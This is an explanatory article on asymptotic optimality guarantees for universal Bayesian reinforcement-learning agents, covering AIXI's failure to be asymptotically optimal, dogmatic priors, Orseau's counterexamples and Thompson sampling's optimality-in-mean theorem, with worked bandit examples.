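# Asymptotic intelligence guarantees for universal Bayesian agents: AIXI, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and agents that match a human

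## What does it mean to prove that an agent is intelligent in the limit?

A universal Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts with almost no knowledge of its world. Its prior is a set of weights over a very large collection of possible worlds, often every world that a computer program could simulate, and it revises those weights as it gains experience. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and most of what researchers know about it and similar agents comes from theorems.

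An asymptotic intelligence guarantee is a theorem that an agent becomes intelligent as its experience grows without bound. It gives no bound on how long this takes. Intelligence here means only that the agent earns high reward in whichever world it inhabits. Some guarantees compare the agent with the best possible policy, others with a particular human. When the agent and the world both behave partly at random, "in the limit" can have several meanings, and an agent can satisfy one but not another.

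### The loop of action, observation and reward

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that collects much of this theory, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. Its history is all the data it has received or emitted.

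A policy gives the probability of each next action, and an environment (or world-model) gives the probability of the next observation and reward after that action. Both may depend on the whole history so far. Together they determine the probability of any finite history, which is the product of their probabilities at each step.

A policy in this sense never changes, but an agent that follows one can still learn. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a single fixed policy can prescribe one kind of behaviour for histories shorter than 100 steps and a very different kind for longer ones, and can adapt its actions to what the history reveals about the environment.

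Most reinforcement learning theory deals with a narrower class of environments, Markov decision processes, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. The latest observation (the "state") therefore contains everything the agent needs to decide. Many useful problems fit this definition. Leike notes that most Atari video games do if four successive frames count as a single observation. But learning methods for these processes typically rely on visiting each state many times, and some environments never return to a state at all. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, where the person it talks to is never in the same state twice.

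Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe a more artificial case, in which the environment shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent correctly labels the number of the current step "prime" or "composite". No finite set of states can reproduce this pattern, because the primes never settle into a repeating cycle. An agent with access to its whole history can find the step number by counting. The general setting covers such cases and, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, includes Markov decision processes as a special case.

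The setting itself is limited to agents with finitely many possible actions and observations. Together with bounded rewards and suitable discounting, this guarantees that an optimal policy exists. The agent is also assumed to be separate from its environment and to affect it only through its actions. This is accurate for a program that plays chess, but less accurate for a robot, because the robot's computer is part of the world it acts on.

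### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

Rewards that continue forever can add up to infinity, so the theory gives each step k a discount weight γₖ, chosen so that all the weights have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onwards. The value of a policy in an environment, from a given history, is then

value at step t = (1/Γₜ) × the expected sum of γₖrₖ over all steps k from t onwards,

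where rₖ is the reward at step k. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy could have in the same environment from the same history. Dividing by Γₜ keeps every value between 0 and 1. It also stops the theorems from being empty: without the division, all values would shrink to zero as the remaining weight ran out, and every agent would approach the optimum for no good reason.

The usual choice is geometric discounting, γₖ = γᵏ for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the next reward carries 10% of the total weight, the one after it 9%, then 8.1%, and so on.

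The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent needs to look. For a tolerance ε, it is the smallest number of steps that holds all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting, the weight left after k steps is γᵏ, so the horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this gives 43.7, which rounds up to 44 steps. Rewards from the 45th step onwards can change the value by less than 0.01, so an agent loses little by planning only 44 steps ahead. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the horizon to 459 steps.

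These horizons stay the same as the agent ages, but other discount functions make it more farsighted. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider the weights 1/(k(k+1)). The remaining weight at step t is then 1/t, and the horizon at a tolerance of 0.01 is 99t, so at step 1,000 the agent looks 99,000 steps ahead. They defend such discounting partly by analogy with people, who generally become less short-sighted with age. The choice of discount function affects what can be proved, because an agent may have to try an unfamiliar plan for a whole effective horizon before it can tell whether the plan works well.

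### What a Bayesian agent believes

The agents in this literature have to learn which environment they are in. If they already knew, they would only have to compute the optimal policy. Each agent starts with a model class, which is a countable set of environments, and gives every environment in it a positive prior weight, with the weights summing to 1. A countable class can include every computable environment, because programs are finite strings and can be listed. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues base the weights on program length, so an environment's prior weight falls exponentially with the length of its shortest program.

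The Bayes mixture is the average of all the environments in the class under these weights, and the agent uses it to make predictions. After each observation and reward, Bayes' rule turns prior weights into posterior ones. An environment's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to what has happened, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to it. The policy's action probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The agent's beliefs should therefore depend on which actions it took and what followed, but not on how it chose those actions.

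A two-armed bandit, the simplest problem with a real choice in it, shows the rule at work. The agent faces a slot machine with two arms and pulls one of them at each step. In environment A the right arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the left arm with probability 1/3; otherwise they pay 0. In environment B the arms are swapped. The agent gives each environment a weight of 1/2, pulls the right arm and wins. Environment A had given this outcome probability 2/3, environment B 1/3, and the mixture 1/2. The posterior weight of A is therefore

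(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

For the next pull of the right arm, the mixture now assigns a win probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, up from 1/2. Each win on the right arm doubles the odds in favour of A and each loss halves them, so a second win would raise the weight of A to 4/5, and a loss after that would return it to 2/3.

The class could also contain an environment C, in which the right arm behaves exactly as in A but the left arm always pays. A and C predict the same results for the right arm, so pulling it never changes the ratio of their weights. An agent that keeps pulling the right arm can therefore come to predict its own future perfectly and still miss that the left arm is better. More generally, Leike shows that if the true environment is in the class, the value that a Bayesian agent expects from its own policy converges to the true value. This result covers only on-policy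 prediction, which is prediction of what follows from the actions the agent tends to take. Judging whether those actions are good requires separate definitions.

### Four definitions of optimality in the limit

No policy can be optimal from the first step in both A and B, because their optimal first pulls differ. A fair test therefore has to allow for the reward an agent loses while learning which environment it is in. The definitions require the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value to vanish, in some sense, as the history grows. Both values are taken in the true environment and from the history the agent has reached. A single policy has to achieve this in every environment of the class.

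Lattimore and Hutter proposed two versions, at first for deterministic environments. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero. When policies or environments are random, this convergence must hold with probability 1. Leike's thesis gives two more definitions. An agent is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap at step t goes to zero as t grows, and asymptotically optimal in probability if, for every tolerance, the probability that the gap at step t exceeds the tolerance goes to zero.

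The last two are equivalent because the gap always lies between 0 and 1. For any ε > 0, the chance that the gap exceeds ε is at most the expected gap divided by ε, and the expected gap is at most ε plus that chance, so if either goes to zero, the other does too. Strong optimality implies all the others. Weak optimality and optimality in mean don't imply each other, and the bandit shows why.

The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues uses environment A as its example. The optimal policy always pulls the right arm and has a value of 2/3. Suppose the class contains only this bandit, so the agent has nothing to learn and only its pattern of mistakes matters. A strongly optimal agent is then one whose probability of pulling the right arm goes to 1. An agent is weakly optimal if the fraction of steps it spends on the right arm goes to 1.

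*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a bandit whose arms give rewards of 0 and 1, and an agent that pulls the left arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the right arm at all other steps. In environment A, each pull of the left arm lowers the expected reward by 1/3. With a discount of 0.9, the immediate reward carries a tenth of the weight, so the agent's value dips by about 0.033 each time. The early dips are deeper because the next mistake is close enough to count as well; at step 8 the gap is about 0.050. The dips never get smaller than 0.033, so the agent is not strongly optimal. It is weakly optimal, because the dips get rarer and the average gap tends to zero. The average is about 0.0026 over the first 1,024 steps and about six millionths over the first million or so. The agent is not optimal in mean, because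 its schedule is not random and so the expected gap at step 1,024, or at step 2²⁰, equals the actual gap of about 0.033.

Strong optimality rules out infinitely many mistakes only for deterministic policies. If an agent pulls the left arm with probability 1/t at step t, it will make this mistake infinitely often with probability 1, because the sum of 1/t diverges. But its value at step t averages over the random choice it is about to make, so the gap is at most 1/(3t). This goes to zero, which makes the agent strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments when the discount function is computable. Cohen and colleagues later got around this result in their 2019 paper by using the same kind of exploration, randomised with a vanishing probability.

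Randomness helps only while the agent has not committed to its next pull. Suppose the last agent is changed so that it starts a visit to the left arm at step t with probability 1/t, and each visit consists of two pulls in a row. After the first pull, the history shows that the second is certain, so the gap at that moment is at least 0.033. This happens infinitely often, so the agent is no longer strongly optimal, though its expected gap still goes to zero.

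Longer commitments to the wrong arm can break weak optimality too. Suppose block n runs from step 2ⁿ to the step before 2ⁿ⁺¹, and at the start of each block the agent decides, with probability 1/n, to pull the left arm, which is the wrong one, throughout. The chance of being in such a bad block goes to zero, and so does the expected gap. But infinitely many bad blocks still occur, again because the sum of 1/n diverges. By the end of each one, the agent has spent at least half its steps so far on the wrong arm, so the running average of the gap climbs back to about 1/6.

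| When the agent pulls the worse arm | Strong | In mean (and in probability) | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 1/t at step t | yes | yes | yes |
| In visits of two pulls, each starting with probability 1/t | no | yes | yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | no | no | yes |
| Throughout block n, with probability 1/n | no | yes | no |

An agent can make bad mistakes and still be optimal in mean if the mistakes become improbable, or weakly optimal if the share of time it spends on them becomes negligible. These two criteria are easy to confuse. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues describes Thompson sampling, an agent that acts on one environment drawn at random from its posterior, as weakly asymptotically optimal. But Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean, and expressly left open whether it is weakly optimal.

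*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a softer form of the strong definition. It calls a policy strong asymptotically ε-optimal if, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays below any level greater than ε. This allows a permanent shortfall of up to ε, but not larger shortfalls that keep recurring, however rarely. The agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 meets the definition for ε = 0.034 but not for ε = 0.03.

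### What the comparison leaves out

All these definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the history the agent has reached. This is harmless in a bandit, where past pulls don't affect the arms' future rewards. In other environments, the agent's own actions may have led it into a trap from which no policy could recover the lost reward. The agent then counts as optimal, because even the best policy would do no better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this when they introduced the definitions, and thought it unavoidable for learning agents in environments that allow irreversible mistakes.

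The definitions also don't specify how soon an agent must act well, so an agent can satisfy any of the four and still act foolishly for the first trillion steps. A stronger kind of result, called "probably approximately correct" in learning theory, would give a step after which the gap is below ε with a stated probability. Leike thinks concrete results of this kind are likely impossible for classes as large as the computable environments.

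A weaker requirement is that the agent do as well as a given human. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, adopt this target for BoMAI, an agent that works in episodes of fixed length and sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions. Value here means expected reward for the rest of the episode, and the comparison again starts from the history the agent has reached. For any positive tolerance, BoMAI's expected reward may fall short of the mentor's by more than that tolerance in only finitely many episodes, with probability 1.

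The difficulty of this target depends on the mentor. In environment A, a mentor who picks an arm by tossing a coin earns 1/2 per step on average. An agent that also averaged 1/2 per step forever would meet the target, even though it would stay 1/6 below the optimum. An agent that earned more than the mentor would also meet it.

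## Is AIXI itself proved to become optimal?

In the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) listed the algorithms that had been proved generally intelligent: AIXI, the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp (a Bayesian agent with extra exploration) and a couple of variants. Cohen gave the list in passing, while discussing BoMAI, and did not define "generally intelligent" there. Thompson sampling and BayesExp have asymptotic guarantees. AIXI is instead guaranteed to earn the highest possible expected reward under its own prior, but in some computable environments it never becomes optimal in any of the four senses. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) state explicitly that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

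### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward in a Bayes mixture of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. An environment's prior weight is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If one environment needs ten bits more than another, it gets 1/1024 of the weight. These lengths depend on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. (The formal definition uses a slightly larger class, in which a program need only approximate an environment's probabilities from below.)

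After a history h, the value of a policy in the mixture is

value in the mixture = Σ w(ν | h) × (value of the policy in ν),

where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class and w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν. This calculation covers plans that depend on what the agent learns along the way. AIXI takes the first action of a policy with the highest value. If several actions tie, it may take any of them, so strictly speaking AIXI is a family of policies.

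AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It tries an unfamiliar action only when the expected gain in later rewards makes up for any expected loss.

### Optimal on average, and Pareto optimal

By definition, AIXI maximizes expected reward under its prior. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that such an agent is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Because every environment has a positive weight in the prior, such a policy would have a higher weighted sum of values than AIXI, whose weighted sum is already the maximum.

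Hutter also proved a "balanced" version, in which a policy that beats AIXI in some environments must lose at least as much in others, after each environment's gain or loss is weighted. But a small loss in a simple environment can offset a much larger gain in a complex one. For example, if the complex environment's shortest program is ten bits longer, a loss of 0.0005 in the simple one could offset a gain of about 0.5.

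Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality can't distinguish AIXI from an agent that takes the same action forever. Suppose policy P did at least as well as policy Q in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two would take different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is Q's, and 0 forever otherwise. Q does better than P there, which is a contradiction. The environment is computable even if Q is not, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action. Leike extended the proof to randomized policies.

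### The self-optimising theorem

Hutter's 2002 paper also defines a policy as self-optimising for a class of environments if its value converges to the optimal value in every environment in the class. The paper proves that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too.

The proof rests on one inequality. At some step, let w be the posterior weight of the true environment. Take any comparison policy, and let D be the gap between its value and the optimal value, averaged over the class with the posterior weights. Then

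gap of the Bayes-optimal policy in the true environment ≤ D / w.

This holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average gap of all policies, and since no gap is negative, the true environment's contribution to that average can't exceed the average itself. For example, if w = 0.05 and the average gap is 0.001, the gap in the true environment is at most 0.02. If the comparison policies approach the optimum in every environment, D goes to zero. Hutter showed that w stays bounded away from zero with probability 1, so the Bayes-optimal policy's gap also goes to zero.

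The exact condition concerns the history that the Bayes-optimal agent has produced. Given that history, there must be policies that could take over at step k and come ever closer to the optimum, in every environment of the class, as k grows. The policies may differ from step to step. It is not enough for another agent, such as Thompson sampling, to become optimal along the history that it produces itself. It is hard to say in advance which actions the Bayes-optimal agent will have taken, so, as Hutter notes, one usually has to prove the condition for all possible sequences of past actions.

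Hutter's main example of a class that meets the condition is a countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. A comparison policy can take over at any point, act at random for a while, estimate from the results how the process works, and then follow the best policy for that estimate. Past actions do no lasting harm because every state remains within reach. For an agent that maximises its average reward over a lifetime of m steps, the random phase in Hutter's proof lasts about m^(2/3) steps, which is 10,000 steps, or 1%, of a million-step lifetime.

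With discounting, the effective horizon must grow without bound, so that the random phase can get longer while taking up a vanishing share of the remaining weight. The weights 1/k² meet this requirement, but geometric discounting does not because its effective horizon is fixed.

AIXI's class of environments is far larger and does not meet the condition. This is a problem even if the true environment is an ergodic Markov decision process, because the theorem requires the comparison policies to succeed in every environment the agent considers possible.

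### A belief that the agent never tests

The condition can fail with only two environments. In both, the agent earns 0.1 per step while it stays put. If it leaves, it earns 1 per step from then on in the true environment, but 0 in the rival environment. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to the rival environment.

| Plan | Value in the true environment (5%) | Value in the rival (95%) | Expected value |
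|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put forever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave now | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The agent stays put and receives 0.1. Both environments gave this outcome probability 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the rival still has 95% at the next step. The agent therefore makes the same choice forever. It predicts its own rewards perfectly from the start, but its value remains 0.9 below the optimum.

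No policy that takes over from this agent can do well in both environments. Let q be the average fraction of the discount weight that remains when the new policy leaves. The new policy's gap is 0.9(1 − q) in the true environment and 0.1q in the rival. Both gaps are 0.09 at q = 0.9, and any other q makes one of them larger, so they can't both go to zero, however long the agent has stayed put.

The agent would leave if it could undo a bad choice. Suppose it could return from the rival environment after one step without reward. With a discount of 0.9, that step has a tenth of the total weight, so a failed attempt would reduce the agent's value from 0.1 to 0.09. If the agent gave the true environment 5% of its belief, leaving would have an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.09, or about 0.136, which is more than the 0.1 it gets by staying. It would leave whenever that belief was above about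 1.1%, or about 0.11% with a discount of 0.99. As the horizon grows, an ever smaller chance of improvement justifies a test that the agent can recover from, which is why Hutter's result for ergodic processes needs a growing horizon.

### Orseau's counterexamples

AIXI can fail to be optimal even without the assumed 95% belief. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The result covers agents with infinite horizons and any static prior, meaning any prior fixed in advance. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. Leike and Hutter cite a 2013 paper by Orseau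 for the same conclusion.

A short argument shows why AIXI stops exploring under any prior that gives every computable environment positive weight and any computable discount function.

In one environment, the agent has two actions, "stay" and "test". Staying gives a reward of 1/2. A test at step t gives no reward and blocks all later reward until at most a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remains, after which the environment returns to normal. If AIXI ran infinitely many tests here, the true value of its policy at the start of each one would be at most 1/t, which goes to zero. A Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy, so the value AIXI expects at those moments would also have to go to zero.

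But that is impossible. The true environment is deterministic and has given probability 1 to everything that happened, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. AIXI therefore always expects at least w/2 from staying forever, and it never chooses a plan that it expects to be worse. So it runs only finitely many tests.

We now change the environment so that, once the last test and its penalty are over, every further test gives reward 1. AIXI has the same history as before, so it acts the same way and never tests again. It receives 1/2 per step forever when it could have received 1. The changed environment is still computable, because its program needs only one extra number, the time of the change. The gap stays at 1/2, so AIXI fails all four definitions of asymptotic optimality.

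Orseau (2011) noted in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that AIXI can converge to suboptimal behaviour in certain situations. Those situations depend on the prior. A better prior might make them rarer or stranger, but no fixed prior over all computable environments can remove them.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter showed that even in simple settings such as bandits, whether AIXI succeeds depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Their main tool is a "dogmatic" prior, which works like the 95% belief but can enforce almost any behaviour.

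The construction starts with any computable deterministic policy, called the dogma, and any ordinary universal mixture. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the dogma, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and scales the ordinary mixture down to a total weight of ε/2, for some small ε. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.

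While the agent follows the dogma, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. Departing from the dogma has value at most ε/(1 + ε), because only the ordinary mixture offers any reward afterwards. AIXI therefore follows the dogma as long as the ordinary mixture gives the dogma a value above ε. The agent that stays put corresponds to ε = 1/19, where leaving has value at most 1/20 and staying has value 1/10.

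With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can get stuck on any bandit arm with positive expected reward, or in any loop of a Markov decision process that gives some reward. Leike and Hutter also consider a task where the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prior is dogmatic about a policy that predicts every third bit correctly, AIXI's average reward is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for an agent that guesses by tossing a coin.

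They also found a prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two possible actions. Every program on their modified machine begins with m extra bits, and if the k-th bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's k-th action for the other one. All combinations of bits carry equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to what it expects to see, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

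These priors are contrived, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. Requiring that the modified machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short programs would still allow some of them. The machine behind the dogmatic prior needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to simulate the ordinary one, which is 5 bits for ε = 1/19. The program for the opposite direction has to describe the dogma, but a dogma like "do nothing" has a short description. The rule would also need a reference machine to measure from, and someone would have to choose that too. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural machine by looking at how likely machines are to simulate one another. This failed because the stable distribution it needed does not exist.

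The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction. Solomonoff induction, the method that AIXI extends, uses the same kind of mixture to predict a sequence without acting on it. A different machine changes the bound on the number of prediction errors only by a constant. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it believed beforehand, so it can correct a bad prior, whereas AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

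### Legg–Hutter intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a numerical measure of intelligence: the reward that an agent can expect across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. In the discounted version that Leike and Hutter use, a policy's score is

Σ w(ν) × (value of the policy in ν at the start),

where w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. This is the value of the policy in AIXI's own mixture before anything has happened. AIXI therefore gets the top score by construction, provided that it uses the same universal Turing machine as the measure.

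With a different universal Turing machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter take a computable policy with a very low score and give AIXI a dogmatic prior that leads it to follow that policy. They can also keep AIXI the same and change how the measure weights environments. Suppose the measure puts 99.9% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With another choice of machine, a policy that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

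Leike and Hutter conclude that no nontrivial and objective optimality result for AIXI remains. They still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for artificial intelligence, but only relative to the choice of machine.

### The defence that AIXI is optimal by its own lights

An agent with good reason to be 95% sure that leaving would be ruinous is right to stay put. If the rival environment were true, an agent that left to find out would lose 0.1 per step forever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) similarly say that AIXI may decide further exploration is not worth the risk, and they call this reasonable. On this view, AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal counts against the definition of asymptotic optimality at least as much as against AIXI.

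But the defence depends on the prior. A universal prior comes from a choice of machine, and almost any behaviour is optimal under some universal prior, so calling AIXI Bayes-optimal tells us little about what it will do until someone specifies the machine. A commenter in the forum thread *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* argued that there is no "correct" prior, and that a prior is good to the extent that it gives a high probability to the actual universe. The commenter thought one could still pick a reasonable prior, such as one over all LISP programs that favours simple ones. That may well be a sensible way to design an agent, but it doesn't prove that the agent will do well.

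*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, Orseau and Legg, 2026) states AIXI's guarantee in these relative terms. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. The paper also credits AIXI with the data efficiency of Solomonoff induction, which has the lowest cumulative prediction error on average over all computable environments. Neither property means that AIXI becomes optimal in whichever environment it inhabits.

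Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's exploration more favorably, saying that it balances exploration and exploitation implicitly and naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. The agent that stays put does stop exploring for this reason, but the belief it holds with 95% certainty is false.

Genewein and colleagues also repeat the usual argument that the choice of universal Turing machine is irrelevant in the limit, since any such machine can simulate any other with a fixed-length program. The 5-bit example shows that this argument fails for AIXI's behaviour. They allow that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Data from outside the agent's own history could help a great deal. A single reliable record of someone else leaving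 and earning 1 would rule out the rival environment, which the agent can never do by staying put.

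## How does Thompson sampling learn to act optimally?

AIXI chooses the plan with the best average result over all the environments it considers possible, so a promising environment to which it assigns 5% probability may never affect what it does. Thompson sampling would have a 5% chance of following the best plan for that environment. William Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933. Leike and colleagues adapted it in 2016 to any countable class of environments, including ones with traps and ones that never return to the same state.

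### The algorithm

The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior, so that an environment with weight 0.05 has a 5% chance of being drawn.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior on everything that happened, and draw again.

A round is the time between two draws. Its length depends on a tolerance ε, which shrinks towards zero over time in the 2016 version. With a discount of 0.9, a round lasts 22 steps when ε is 0.1, 44 when it is 0.01 and 66 when it is 0.001.

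AIXI could stay forever on a reward of 0.1 per step because it assigned 95% probability to a false environment in which leaving was ruinous. A Thompson sampling agent with the same beliefs leaves as soon as it draws the other environment. This takes 20 draws on average, so the agent waits about 19 rounds of 44 steps, or 836 steps, and then earns 1 per step. It would also leave, just as surely, if the ruinous environment were the true one.

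*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, contrasts a Bayesian agent, which averages over environments, with Thompson sampling, which averages over their optimal policies. The two can still behave similarly if the model class contains the Bayes mixture itself as one of its environments. If the prior gives the mixture a weight of 99%, the Thompson sampling agent acts like AIXI in 99% of its rounds and explores only in the rest.

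A policy may depend only on the history, so the agent can't rely on a separate memory of which environment it drew. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) writes out the equivalent policy step by step. Partway through a round, this policy weights each environment by its posterior at the last draw and by how well that environment's optimal policy fits the actions taken since. An environment whose optimal policy would have acted differently gets no weight until the next draw.

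### Why the agent commits to a whole round

Some plans reveal nothing until they are complete. Leike gives an example in which a long path may open at some unknown time, or never. The agent can find out only by walking the whole path, which takes one effective horizon. A failed walk shows that the path was closed this time, but it could open later. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep making these full-horizon walks forever.

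Suppose the path is ten steps long and models in which it is open have 5% of the posterior. An agent that commits to its draw has a 5% chance of walking the path in any given round. If it drew a new model at every step, it would have to draw an optimistic one ten times in a row, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion. With a fixed horizon, this would still happen eventually. With a growing horizon, the agent needs more and more optimistic draws in a row, and at some point it may never get them again.

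*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) originally proposed Thompson sampling for general environments, drawing a policy at every step, and called it the Bayesian control rule. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) then proved that the agent's action probabilities converge, with probability 1, to those of the right policy. In the proof, the right policy's chance of being chosen at each step stays above some positive level, so it sometimes runs for any given finite number of steps in a row.

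That is a stronger kind of convergence than Leike and colleagues claim, but it needs a finite set of models and two further assumptions. The first, "boundedness", requires the evidence against a wrong model to stay within a fixed distance of its expected amount, with high probability, however long the agent runs. Even the simple bandit with win probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 violates this. Each pull shifts the log-odds between the two environments up or down by log 2, and the typical deviation from the expected total grows with the square root of the number of pulls, reaching about 65 after 10,000 pulls and about 650 after a million.

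The second assumption, "consistency", requires that if a model cannot be distinguished from the truth by following the correct policy, the model's own policy must become the same as the correct one. This rules out a class that contains environments A and C from the earlier bandit, because the right arm behaves the same in both but the better arm differs. Thompson sampling still handles that case easily. If A is true and the agent draws C, it pulls the left arm, and the first loss refutes C. Leike and colleagues call both assumptions arguably quite strong, and their theorem uses neither.

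### Models that are about right, too hopeful or too gloomy

Leike explains why the method works by sorting the models that the agent can draw into three kinds. Some have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give, and the rest predict less.

A bandit with three arms and fixed payoffs shows what happens when the agent draws each model in the table. The first model is the true one.

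| Model | Weight | Arm 1 pays | Arm 2 pays | Arm 3 pays | Arm it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About right | 10% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Too hopeful | 30% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Too gloomy | 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the agent draws the hopeful model, it pulls arm 3, gets 0.2 instead of the predicted 1, and drops the model. If it draws the gloomy model, it pulls arm 1 and gets 0.5. All three models predict that reward, so the agent learns nothing, and an agent that acted only on the gloomy model would never discover that the model is wrong.

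But the agent sometimes draws the true model. It then pulls arm 2 and gets 0.7, which refutes the pessimistic model. On average, the agent needs about eight draws to eliminate both wrong models. The true model can't be eliminated, so the agent always has some chance of drawing it, which lets it discover that arm 2 gives more reward than the pessimistic model predicts.

The agent may lose a lot of reward by testing models that predict high reward. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one safe arm that gives a reward slightly below 1 and many other arms, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 100 other arms and the safe one gives 0.99. AIXI would pull the safe arm forever if it considered the other arms equally likely to be the good one and had a discount of 0.9. The Thompson sampling agent tries about 50 wrong arms first, and it stays with each for a whole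 round even though the first pull shows that the arm is wrong. With rounds of 44 steps, it gets no reward for almost 2,200 steps. The good arm then gives only 0.01 more per step than the safe one, so the agent needs about 215,000 more steps to make up the loss.

Thompson sampling can also miss useful information. In their shorter paper, Leike and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Lattimore and Szepesvári about a bandit problem where the fastest way to learn is to take an action already known to be inferior. Thompson sampling rarely takes that action, because it is optimal in hardly any of the models the method could draw.

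### The theorem and its proof

The 2016 theorem says that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of a countable class. The true environment must be in the class, but the prior needs no special form beyond giving every environment a positive weight. The discount weights need only have a finite sum. (In environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes, the theorem also leads to a bound on the total reward lost.)

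The argument about models that predict high or low rewards is easy to make precise when environments are deterministic. When rewards are random, a reward lower than predicted may be due to chance, so Leike and colleagues use a different proof.

It begins with the fact that the posterior settles down. In the two-armed bandit, environment A has a weight of 2/3 after one win on the right arm. The mixture gives a second win probability 5/9, which would raise the weight to 4/5, and a loss probability 4/9, which would lower it to 1/2. The expected new weight is

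5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3,

the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. The probabilities here are the mixture's, but the true environment is part of the mixture. Anything the mixture considers impossible is therefore impossible in the true environment too, and the posterior converges there as well.

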